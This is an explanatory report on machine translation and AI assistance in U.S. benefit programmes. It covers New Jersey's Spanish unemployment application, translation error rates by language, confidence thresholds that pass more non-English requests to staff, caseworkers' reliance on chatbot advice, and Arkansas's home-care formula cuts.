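
An agency can check the translation of a form or standard letter once and then use it for thousands of people, whereas it cannot check each of a chatbot's answers before someone reads it. New Jersey checked the translation of its unemployment insurance application this way. Many other public websites rely on tools that translate a page on the spot, and nobody reviews the result.

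### New Jersey's Spanish application

Before April 2024, New Jersey's application for unemployment insurance was available only in English. In U.S. Digital Response's *Social safety net 2.0*, a call centre worker describes Spanish speakers who paid outside companies to file claims they could have filed themselves for free. The state's approved translation vendors did not know the vocabulary of unemployment insurance, so bilingual call centre staff helped with translations on top of their regular work.

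U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that lends technology workers to governments, spent eight months with the state's labour department on a Spanish version. The team first rewrote the questions in plain English and tested them, then translated them into plain Spanish and tested them again. A professional translated the text, and unemployment insurance staff who were native Spanish speakers then reviewed it. Fifteen Spanish speakers from ten countries also helped to write or test the text. U.S. Digital Response's *Plain Spanish Glossary of Unemployment Insurance Terms* (2023) lists the terms that worked.

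People therefore produced the Spanish application, and language models came later, to translate more material. U.S. Digital Response's *AI translation assistants for unemployment insurance benefits* (2024) explains the method. An employee uploads the glossary and a translation guide to a tool such as ChatGPT or Claude and adds written instructions. The model drafts a translation, and a native speaker edits it. U.S. Digital Response sometimes calls this "fine-tuning", but these steps only give the model better material to work from and do not retrain it.

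In a pilot, this method was three times as fast as the usual one, and the translations scored over 90% for accuracy. Eleven Spanish speakers from six countries found very little difference between the model's translations and those of human experts. Their finding is good evidence that the Spanish was readable, but weaker evidence that it was correct, because people who need the Spanish version often cannot check it against the English rule. U.S. Digital Response therefore recommends that a translator and an expert on the programme also review each text.

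Its toolkit is less strict with agencies without bilingual staff. It suggests that they ask the model for alternative versions and score them with a rubric. Elsewhere, it suggests that the model can score its own work. A model that misinterpreted a term when translating it may well score the error as correct.

Illinois has since put the glossary into the machine translation tool for its unemployment insurance website. New Jersey extended the work to paid family and medical leave and to Haitian Creole, according to the New Jersey Department of Labor's *New Jersey Honored by US Digital Response for Leading AI Solutions* (2025). The announcement describes translations that need "minimal edits from native speakers" but gives no error rates. Error rates would matter most for Haitian Creole, which has far less training text than Spanish.

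### Did the new form save 80% of applicants' time?

U.S. Digital Response's *How New Jersey is using generative AI to scale their human-centered approach* reports that the new application takes 80% less time than the old one. The published figures disagree about how long the old one took:

| Source | Old application | New application | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Digital Response, case study | average over 3 hours | 28 minutes | at least 84% |
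| U.S. Digital Response, toolkit | average 4 hours | under 30 minutes | at least 88% |
| New Jersey Department of Labor, 2025 | average session of 40–45 minutes | half finish in under 22 minutes | about 50% |

The last row comes from the New Jersey Department of Labor's *Removing barriers to unemployment insurance benefits* (2025), which the state submitted for an award. The old system locked people out and lost unfinished applications, so the longer times may include breaks and restarts that a single session does not. The comparisons also seem to mix a median with an average. Nava, which helped build the new system, reports in *Delivering a human-centered claimant portal for New Jersey unemployment insurance* that half of claimants finish within 28 minutes. The old figure is an average, which a few very slow applications can raise a great deal.

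Translation can explain little of this saving, because the figures cover all applicants, including those who used English. The New Jersey Department of Labor's *Governor Murphy, Acting U.S. Labor Secretary Su, Commissioner Asaro-Angelo Highlight New Online* (2024) lists the other changes. The state removed 19% of the questions, reworded others, let people save their answers and made the form work on phones. A plain-language redesign in 2022 had already cut the average time by 47 minutes, according to the New Jersey Department of Labor (2023).

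The same is true of two other results. Route Fifty's *Inside the Department of Labor’s collaboration with New Jersey* (2024) reports that 14% fewer applications needed manual review because the new form helped people answer correctly. The number of claimants who correctly went on to verify their identity rose by 20%, which Nava credits to a redesigned confirmation page. Spanish speakers may have gained more than others from some of these changes, because more than 70% of people who open the application in Spanish use a mobile device, compared with up to half of all applicants.

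The claim most relevant to translation is that Spanish and English speakers now do equally well. The toolkit says in one place that the two groups have equal completion rates and in another that they have equal completion times. The state reports only equal times, which leave out everyone who gave up and so don't show whether equal shares of each group finish. If 90 of every 100 English speakers finished but only 60 of every 100 Spanish speakers did, both groups could still average 28 minutes. Equal times are still a good sign, since a confusing translation would probably slow people down.

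The increase in the proportion of applications in Spanish is a better sign that the translation helped, though the state didn't say in its announcement how large the increase was. All these results come from the state and its partners, with no outside evaluation. The state could have measured the effect of translation during the launch, when it moved claimants to the new form in stages. It would have needed to give some Spanish speakers the new form only in English and compare them with those who could choose Spanish.

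### How a benefit term goes wrong

Unemployment insurance is hard to translate partly because the original English is hard to understand. The U.S. Department of Labor warns that "laid off", "fired" and "quit" can differ in nuance between states, and that people who don't understand a term may answer wrongly or not apply. NELP (2025), a workers' rights campaign group, cites the department's finding that applicants did better when asked a simple question about why their job ended.

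New Jersey's toolkit shows each stage of translating one such term, "discharged". In the original English, the term means that an employer dismissed a worker for any reason other than a lack of work. Misconduct can disqualify the worker from benefits for a time, but an employer can also discharge a worker for poor performance.

The model's draft translated the term as "despido con causa" (dismissal with cause), with "despido justificado" (justified dismissal) as an alternative. A claimant dismissed for working too slowly might think that ticking this box meant agreeing with the employer. The editor removed "despido justificado" and changed "benefits" to "unemployment benefits". The editor also added the English word "fired" in brackets, which may help claimants recognise the term on English documents. The edited version keeps "con causa", which some readers might still take to imply fault.

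The original English gives failure to meet "deadlines or quotas" as a reason for discharge, but the plain English version, written before the translation began, mentions only deadlines. A warehouse worker who lost her job over a quota would not find her situation in either the plain English or the Spanish. An editor who compared the Spanish only with the plain English would not notice the omission.

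Mistranslating a small word can also change what a reader does. In 2021, Virginia's health department stated on its English website that the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required". The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports that machine translation rendered this in Spanish as "not necessary", which could suggest to readers that they had no reason to get it. A benefit notice that describes an interview as "not required" for one group could mislead people in the same way once translated. "May not" can also be mistranslated, because it expresses doubt in "you may not qualify" but forbids something in "you may not reapply before June".

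Deadlines can mislead readers even when translation software leaves the date unchanged. If a notice asks for proof of income by 04/05/2027, meaning April 5, someone from Mexico or Colombia may read the date as 4 May and reply a month late. Writing out the month in the English version would prevent this in every language.

Consistency is harder to check because errors appear only when someone compares documents. For example, an application might use "despido" for a dismissal, while a later notice, translated with a different tool, uses "cese". Both words are reasonable, but a claimant may not realise that the notice refers to the answer she already gave. A shared glossary is mainly useful for preventing such mismatches.

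### Why translating back into English misses errors

An agency without bilingual staff might check a translation by having software translate it back into English. This can catch an omission or a completely wrong word, but it can miss an error when a word has two meanings in one of the languages.

"Discharged", for example, can also mean that someone has left hospital. If a tool translates "You were discharged on May 3" as "Le dieron de alta el 3 de mayo", a Spanish reader would understand that she left hospital that day. Translating the Spanish back into English gives the original sentence, so the check doesn't reveal the error.

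The Virginia error could pass the check for a similar reason. Spanish "no es necesaria" can return to English as either "is not necessary" or "is not required", and the second version would conceal the error. The ambiguous date would also come back unchanged. The check also doesn't show whether the translation is easy to read, because the software may turn unnatural Spanish into smooth English. A reviewer who knows both languages and the programme can catch these problems, and claimants can point out what they still don't understand.

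### Error rates by language

The most useful measurements come from hospitals, whose discharge instructions resemble benefit notices in that they tell people what to do and when. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families and split them into 148 short sections. Professional translators and a Microsoft machine translation system each translated them into four languages. Other translators then scored both versions without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error serious enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient:

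| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation rendered "feeding tube" as "test tube", and another rendered "changes in sensation" as "changes in poetry". A reader might notice those errors. A third translation left out an instruction to take rescue medicine, and the family would have had no sign from the remaining text that anything was missing.

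The Somali result is bad enough that a family might be safer with the English page and an interpreter on the phone. Lack of data is one likely cause. The hospital had 1,917 approved Spanish translations and 216 Chinese ones to give the system as extra training material, but the vendor did not offer this option for Somali. In a preliminary test on two instructions per language, the extra material improved only the Vietnamese output. New Jersey's success with a Spanish glossary may therefore not carry over to other languages, although New Jersey used a different method, which was to give a language model instructions.

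The Seattle system was a dedicated translation program, and newer language models may do better. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot made potentially harmful errors in Albanian and Portuguese, mostly with abbreviations and explanations of a diagnosis, while ChatGPT-4 made none. The researchers used only four short instructions, in September 2024, which is too few to measure rare errors reliably. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet translated a sample of 100 instructions accurately.

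Machine translation can get most sentences right and still leave errors in most notices. The review *Beyond translation* describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, they got about 89% and 80% right, respectively. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, about 88% of 20-sentence notices will contain at least one error (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an agency should still ask for error rates per notice as well as per sentence.

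### What public websites offer

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that agencies rely too much on machine translation, and its survey of websites shows how common the practice is. Its researchers examined the websites of 80 randomly selected counties, the SNAP websites of the 31 states that contain them, and 153 hospital websites. They distinguished translations built into a website from links to a tool such as Google Translate:

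| | SNAP websites | County websites | Hospital websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 13% | 53% | 82% |
| Built-in translation only | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| Machine translation only | 19% | 44% | 7% |
| Both | 55% | 4% | 8% |

When a SNAP website had only one built-in language besides English, it was always Spanish. Speakers of other languages therefore depend more on machine translation, which tends to be least accurate for those languages. Only three of the 31 SNAP websites warned that translations might contain errors.

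Some people may not find the translation tool. On Georgia's SNAP website, a Chinese speaker had to click a button labelled "¿Habla Español?" to open the menu with other languages. Pop-up blockers, which some library computers use, can also stop these tools from working. Hospitals rarely translated their websites, but 88% offered some other language resource, such as a phone number for an interpreter.

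The survey researchers did not test the accuracy of the translations, and they point out that machines may have produced some of the built-in ones too. They looked only at home pages and the pages near the SNAP login, not at forms or notices. The finding of overreliance rests more on earlier accuracy studies and on testimony. A legal-aid lawyer from Philadelphia told the Commission that staff sometimes use Google Translate because reaching a phone interpreter takes too long.

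The Commission also wrote to 121 community organisations and received 20 replies. Most respondents said that Spanish speakers were well served but that speakers of less common languages had trouble getting interpreters. The sample is small, but the replies fit the error rates from Seattle.

### The cost of waiting

There are strong reasons not to use unreviewed translations, but requiring a human translator can mean that people get their letter in English. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation commonly takes several days. A SNAP applicant who misses an interview must ask for another within 30 days of applying, so a correct translation could arrive too late.

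Human translations aren't always accurate either. In the Seattle study, 20 of the 34 professionally translated Chinese instructions contained at least one serious error, compared with 30 of the machine versions. An agency that compares machine translation with a perfect human translation will therefore overestimate the risk of using it.

Whether review is worth the cost depends heavily on how many people will read the text. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report for the California Health Care Foundation, puts professional translation at about $0.10 to $0.30 a word, or $100 to $300 per language for a 1,000-word notice. That is very little for a template that thousands of households will receive, so skipping review to save money is hard to justify. The same rate, plus the delay, is much harder to justify for a paragraph that a caseworker writes to one family.

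According to Haynes, Californian health organisations use AI mainly to support human translators on low-risk material, such as reminders about preventive care. Vendors claim that this can cut costs by 50% to 70%, although the saving depends on how much checking a text needs. One vendor, Jaide Health, has translators sort their corrections into style changes, clarity changes and critical errors of meaning. An agency that kept such a record would know which languages still needed a full review.

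Appointment reminders are a fairly safe place to start, but even simple instructions can go wrong. Haynes cites earlier research in which a tool turned "take with food" into "eat it as food". Translations of denials and deadlines need a qualified reviewer, as federal health rules already require for machine translations of critical text. When a letter to one household cannot wait for review, the agency could send the English original with a clearly labelled machine translation and an interpreter's phone number. This is reasonable for Spanish, where measured error rates are low. For Somali, the agency should probably leave out the machine translation and have an interpreter call the family instead, until a test shows that the translation does more good than harm.

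## Human review as a safeguard: two experiments

A bilingual reviewer can catch a bad translation before a family acts on it, and agencies rely on people in similar ways elsewhere. Software can pass a call to an employee when it can't reliably identify what the caller wants, and a caseworker can decide whether to use a chatbot's suggested answer. Human review works only if the right cases reach a person and that person notices what is wrong with them. Two experiments from 2026 tested these conditions separately, one with software that selects which requests to pass on and the other with caseworkers who received a chatbot's advice.

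### Which requests reach a person

Software that sorts requests can give each possible answer a probability. The agency then sets a confidence threshold, such as 0.9. If the most likely answer reaches the threshold, the software acts on it, and otherwise it passes the request to a person. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = requests handled automatically / all requests

selective error = wrong answers among the requests handled automatically / requests handled automatically

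Raising the threshold usually lowers both, so fewer mistakes go unchecked but staff have more to review.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single confidence threshold treats all languages equally. The researchers sent 1,000 everyday voice-assistant commands, each in 51 languages, to commercial classifiers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The classifiers had to match each command to one of 59 possible requests, such as setting an alarm or playing music. For "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's classifier chose the right request in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. At a threshold of 0.9, the software would answer the English speaker at once and send the other two to a person.

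This was a paired test, since the versions of each command differed only in language. The main result counts only commands that a classifier got right in both English and the other language:

gap = share handled automatically in English − share handled automatically in the other language

English had an advantage over each of the 50 other languages on all three classifiers. The average gap was 11.2 percentage points for OpenAI's classifier, 11.7 for Microsoft's and 8.6 for Perplexity's, and these gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

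The size of the disadvantage varied greatly by language. The table shows coverage for all 1,000 commands, including those the classifiers got wrong:

| Language | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Spanish | 53% | 70% | 72% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Vietnamese | 54% | 71% | 73% |
| Tagalog | 49% | 56% | 63% |
| Arabic | 43% | 60% | 64% |
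| Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Khmer | 32% | 37% | 51% |

Most people with limited English proficiency (LEP) in the United States speak Spanish, Chinese or Vietnamese, and coverage in those languages was only 4 to 6 points below English. The larger gaps affect smaller groups, who also have the most trouble finding interpreters. Haitian Creole and Somali were not among the 51 languages.

With OpenAI's classifier, 410 of every 1,000 English requests would go to a person, compared with 640 of every 1,000 Swahili ones. Not all of this extra review is wasted. The share of requests that the classifier got right but still passed on is:

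accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

For English this is 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949, or about 22%, and for Swahili it is about 32%. So of the 230 extra Swahili requests, about 100 had correct answers that didn't need checking, and about 130 had mistakes that the threshold correctly stopped.

Yao and colleagues measured how often the software passed requests on, but not how this affected the people who sent them. Some callers would be glad to reach a person. But if few employees speak Swahili, the same threshold could leave Swahili speakers waiting much longer than English speakers.

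### Why a calibration check can miss the gap

A vendor might check whether its software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them will be correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by probability and averages the difference between the probability and the share of correct answers in each group.

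A classifier can pass this check in two languages and still treat their speakers differently. Suppose it receives 100 requests in each language. In the first, it gives 70 answers a probability of 0.95 and 30 a probability of 0.45. In the second, it gives all 100 a probability of 0.8. If the probabilities are accurate, it gets about 80 requests right in each language. But with a threshold of 0.9, it handles 70 requests automatically in the first language and none in the second.

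An agency that checked only calibration would have missed a similar problem with OpenAI's classifier. Its coverage was detectably lower than in English for 45 of the 50 languages. But its expected calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish any language's error from that figure.

Differences in accuracy do not explain the whole gap either. When the researchers recalculated coverage as if each classifier were right 75% of the time in every language, coverage was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher for English on average.

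### What translating requests first does and does not fix

An agency could translate every request into English before classifying it. When Yao and colleagues did this with a small OpenAI model, the average gap on requests answered correctly in both languages fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With OpenAI's classifier, coverage in Swahili rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English.

The commands were originally in English, and translating them back restored the original wording in 18.4% of the translations, but leaving those out hardly changed the result. The researchers also tested requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written themselves and that people had translated into English. The classifiers handled the English versions automatically 25 to 33 points more often, so the advantage of English does not depend on the other version being a stilted translation.

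However, translation raised the selective error for Swahili from 5.8% to 7.1% on OpenAI's classifier. Because the software also handled many more Swahili requests, the number of wrong answers that nobody checked roughly doubled, from about 21 to 41 per 1,000, compared with 30 in English. If the translation is wrong, the classifier may still be confident in its answer and never pass the case to a person. Even with translation, coverage for Khmer remained 14 to 17 points below English on each classifier.

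Another possible remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. A lower threshold for Swahili would send fewer correct answers to staff but let more wrong ones through. When the researchers set thresholds to aim for a 5% selective error in every language, English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average for the others. Translating first reduced that lead to between 7 and 14 points.

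Separate thresholds also require test data. The researchers used a statistical test that approves a threshold only if it shows with 90% confidence that the selective error is at most 5%. With 300 labelled requests per language, which a state may not have in Khmer, the test approved a threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's classifier, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

### From voice commands to benefit claims

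Benefit claims are usually harder to interpret than a request for the time. The researchers also ran a smaller test that required closer reading. OpenAI's classifier received 300 pairs of sentences in each of 15 languages and had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This task is more like checking whether a landlord's letter supports what an applicant wrote about her rent.

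The threshold protected people much less on this task. In English, the classifier handled 68% of the pairs automatically and got 11% of those wrong. In Urdu, it handled only 47% automatically and got 29% of those wrong. Urdu speakers would get both more referrals to staff and more unchecked mistakes.

A model can have high coverage in every language and still make many errors. One small open model handled 71% to 83% of the pairs automatically, depending on the language, but its selective error reached 34%. An agency needs to measure both coverage and selective error for each language on its own requests.

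### How caseworkers used a chatbot's suggestions

The second experiment tested how people use advice from software. Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in the Los Angeles area. These caseworkers help clients apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that state agencies often make, so the questions were harder than the caseworkers' usual work.

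The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Language models had written the suggestions in advance, and SNAP experts had helped select the most helpful correct ones and the most plausible wrong ones. This let the researchers control how often each caseworker saw a wrong suggestion. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%.

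Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right on average. Those with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate scored 57.1%, and those with one that was 96% to 100% accurate scored 76.3%. Even the less accurate chatbots helped on average, but caseworkers would have scored higher still by accepting every suggestion: about 63% with the less accurate chatbots and 98% with the more accurate ones.

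For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion. The table shows how often caseworkers answered these questions correctly:

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| All 35 | 19% | 38% | 73% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer by themselves. Accuracy on these fell by three-fifths, which Gosciak and colleagues round up to two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell almost as much on the 11 medium questions.

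The figures can also show how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. If it is right with probability p, the expected accuracy of the caseworkers is:

p × accuracy after a correct suggestion + (1 − p) × accuracy after a wrong one

On the hard questions, this exceeds the 22% that caseworkers achieved alone when p is above about 17%. On the easy questions, p must be above about 81% to exceed what they achieved alone. An agency might therefore benefit from offering a chatbot for unusual cases and discouraging its use for rules that staff know. Nava's chatbot, which inspired the study, scored 85% on the study's multiple-choice questions but only 76% on the same questions in free-text form. It may be more accurate than 76% on easy questions, so these figures do not show that it would make caseworkers worse at them.

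The danger is greater when a rule depends on who the client is. For example, SNAP applicants can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income only if they are over 60 or disabled. Caseworkers answered 33% of such questions correctly without help and only 7% after a wrong suggestion. There were only four of these questions, but the risk to disabled clients is serious because a chatbot that states the general rule can sound right while missing the exception that applies to them.

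### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The caseworkers both followed wrong advice (overreliance) and rejected correct advice (underreliance). Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and improvements above 90% helped them little. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than overreliance as chatbots improve.

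Both problems seem to arise because caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not depend significantly on the chatbot's quality. Those who had agreed more often on earlier questions were more likely to agree on later ones. Experience made little difference.

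The results count against assuming that any answer a caseworker has approved is safe, but they do not show that agencies should remove the caseworker and let an accurate chatbot answer clients directly. The suggestions were unusually clear because experts had selected them, and nobody had to work out what to ask. The caseworkers also could not look anything up, though in practice many use Google every day. A caseworker may also notice that a client has left out something important, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure.

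Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the exact policy text behind each suggestion so that caseworkers can check it. This would help only those with the time and motivation to read it. In the experiment, 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check, and suggestions saved almost no time (a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without). Warnings about a chatbot's limits have had little success in earlier research and may make people distrust correct answers too.

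The researchers also mention confidence scores, which would show a caseworker how likely a suggestion is to be right. But the experiment with 51 languages shows that software can give a correct answer a much lower score in Swahili than in English. Caseworkers who trusted the scores might therefore reject more correct answers for Swahili-speaking clients.

### The Los Angeles pilot

Caseworkers also have to use a tool before it can help or mislead them. Nava tested its chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it. Users sent 14 questions each on average, about one a week, and use declined over time. It stayed higher at sites with active training and support from colleagues.

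Nava PBC reported that some caseworkers ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, wanted local information the chatbot didn't have, or preferred official websites. Some feared passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer had last been updated. This concern is reasonable, given how much SNAP's rules changed in 2025.

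The pilot produced no clear evidence that the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier. The results on caseworkers' effort to learn the rules and their stress were promising but inconclusive, because too few people took part and answered the final survey. About 40% would recommend the chatbot enthusiastically, but the overall satisfaction score of 11 implies that about 29% gave it a low rating.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* says the trial and the pilot together showed that the chatbot made caseworkers 40% more accurate. The figure almost certainly comes from the trial alone, where average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, a relative increase of 44%. The caseworkers in the trial saw prepared suggestions, not the working chatbot. Neither study measured whether more clients received benefits.

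The chatbot could translate, but Chen and colleagues found that caseworkers' knowledge of clients' languages and cultures added to what it could do. Its answers were at a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, so a caseworker would usually have to simplify an answer before reading it to a client. In doing so, the caseworker could correct mistakes or introduce new ones.

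### A more encouraging result from Colorado

Reviewers seem to do better when they know the subject well and can rewrite what the software produces. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight Colorado employees who decide unemployment insurance claims drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers on 200 past claims. They had a language model's help in some weeks but not in others.

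Staff used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it 1% of the time. Other staff, who did not know how each version was written, preferred the edited drafts to the model's originals. Magesh and colleagues report no evidence that staff relied on the model too much or too little.

This is good evidence that experienced staff can improve a draft, but weaker evidence that they would catch a serious error. The researchers did not plant known mistakes, and the employees did not have to hurry through a backlog. A list of questions is also easier to review than a statement about eligibility, because a reviewer can delete a pointless question without knowing its answer.

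The tool did not improve the average quality of the drafts or save significant time compared with employees working alone, even though all eight said it was useful. An agency that relied on staff opinion would have judged the tool more favourably than one that measured results. The researchers chose claims from people with different language preferences but do not report results by language.

### Reviewing a language one cannot read

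Neither of the two main experiments tested a reviewer who could not read the claimant's language. Most of the Los Angeles caseworkers helped clients in Spanish, but the researchers did not vary the language of the questions. There appears to be no published test of benefits staff reviewing software output in a language they cannot read.

The closest evidence comes from a museum in Washington, D.C., where Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish-speaking woman find a lost item (*Toward Machine Translation Literacy*). Visitors saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which contained errors, and chose the picture that matched each message. One message said that the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which were on the floor near a lift. The translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which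 pointed visitors to a wall of sticky notes instead.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the errors and chose equally well whether the translation was correct or incorrect. Those with little or no Spanish did significantly worse when an error pointed to the wrong picture. The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any errors, even awkward phrases such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument, which other English speakers had spotted when the researchers prepared the test. The visitors were no less confident when a translation was wrong.

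Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to check them, not because they were sure they were right. A caseworker reading a translated statement about a job loss is in much the same position. But the study's setting was very different, since the visitors had nothing at stake and had to choose quickly, while a caseworker has the rest of the file and can ask the claimant.

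Trained readers might do better. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) classified 325 of 333 reported translation errors, or about 98%, as detectable from the translated text alone. But this measures whether a reader could notice an error in principle, and a busy employee might still miss it. It also covers only reported errors, and an error such as a missing "not" may leave no trace in the translated text.

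Reviewers who read the language can still misjudge how certain the software's answers are. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people difficult trivia questions and the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied heavily on confident wording in all five languages, and they were more likely in Japanese than in English to rely on an answer that expressed doubt. A cautious phrase that makes a reviewer check an answer in English may therefore not work in translation. The models in the study date from 2024, but newer ones still need a way to signal doubt.

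Until someone tests benefits staff directly, an agency has good reason to send cases in another language to employees who read it, along with the claimant's original words. Relying on those employees makes the imbalance in the first experiment more serious. If software passes on 640 of every 1,000 Swahili requests and only one employee in the office reads Swahili, careful review could take so long that a claimant misses the deadline the review was supposed to help them meet.

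## Wrongful cuts in Arkansas, Michigan and the Medicaid renewals

Human review did little to protect claimants in two well-documented American failures. In Arkansas, the nurses who assessed disabled people could not change the hours of care set by a formula. In Michigan, employees who handled suspected unemployment fraud could end up applying the same rules as the software. Both systems used fixed rules written by people, not language models, but their mistakes reached households in the same way as those of newer tools, through an unclear or unread notice followed by a short deadline. Florida's Medicaid renewals from 2023 had a related problem, because many people who needed help could not get through on the phone.

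### Arkansas: a formula for home-care hours

ARChoices is a Medicaid programme in Arkansas that pays carers to help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed. For about 17 years, a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours of care. In January 2016 the state began using a formula to set the hours. Nurses still asked the 286 questions in the assessment, but software used the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours between 6 and 81 a week. Nurses could not move anyone to a different group, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

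Only about 60 of the answers affected the result. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours of care a month.

People had little warning. In December 2015 the state told them by letter that the programme was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". The public notice of the new rule mentioned a pay rate increase but not the new way of setting hours. The rule itself was in a 242-page packet.

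By May 2016 the formula had cut care hours for 47% of the people in the programme, or about 4,000, and increased them for 43%. The seven people who sued in state court had lost 43% of their hours on average. One of them, Louella Jones, has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis. When her hours fell from 40 a week to 19, she went without food because she could not prepare meals, and had to stay in soiled clothes.

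Her lawyers argued that the formula hit the most severely disabled people hardest. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people in the programme, bases this claim on about 100 people who had asked Legal Aid for help. This is weak evidence, since people with large cuts had the most reason to call a lawyer. The state released no figures on the size of the cuts and increases, which could have settled the matter.

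According to the same guide, someone who lost hours had 30 days to appeal, but only 10 if she wanted to keep her old hours until the hearing. If she then lost, she would owe the state for the extra care. To find grounds for her appeal, she could look through the 18-page report the state sent her on her assessment. She might spot a wrong answer there, but she had no practical way to check what the formula had done with the answers. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, said that at one point only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

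### The mistakes that a trial exposed

Two faults in the software became known only after people sued. In a federal trial in 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the professor who had developed the formula, to work out the correct group for a woman named Ethel Jacobs. His answer differed from the software's. The state then admitted that it had used the wrong calculation and said it would restore her hours.

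The software company had installed a version of the formula that did not account for problems related to diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of the people in the programme. He considered the choice between the two versions marginal and did not call it an error. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Its president accepted that this was a mistake.

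An ordinary appeal was unlikely to uncover either fault, because a person appealing saw only her own case and the hearing officer had no second calculation to compare it with. The agency was little better placed to find them. The head of the division that ran ARChoices and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The department had also lost the data behind the number of hours for each group. De Liban told Axios that the state had not projected the size of the cuts and had used the formula for more than a year and a half before anyone on its staff could explain it.

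Officials defended the change by saying nurses' judgements left room for favouritism, and a formula should at least treat people with the same answers alike. The Arkansas Department of Human Services said the federal government had also approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. But Fries said he had advised states to phase in such formulas and let staff adjust some results, and that Arkansas had not listened.

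Cutting home care does not necessarily save money, because people whose care is cut may move into institutions. Arkansas estimated the average total cost of serving someone in ARChoices, its home-care program, at $18,170, compared with $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution. Some of the people who sued had considered moving to an institution.

### Repairing the cuts

In November 2016 Jacobs won her federal claim that the state's notices were inadequate but lost her claim that the programme lacked clear standards, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. The state could therefore keep the formula if it explained its decisions better. In the second lawsuit, in state court, a judge stopped the state in February 2017 from reassessing the seven people who had sued. In May 2018 he barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. By then the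 formula had been in use for more than two years.

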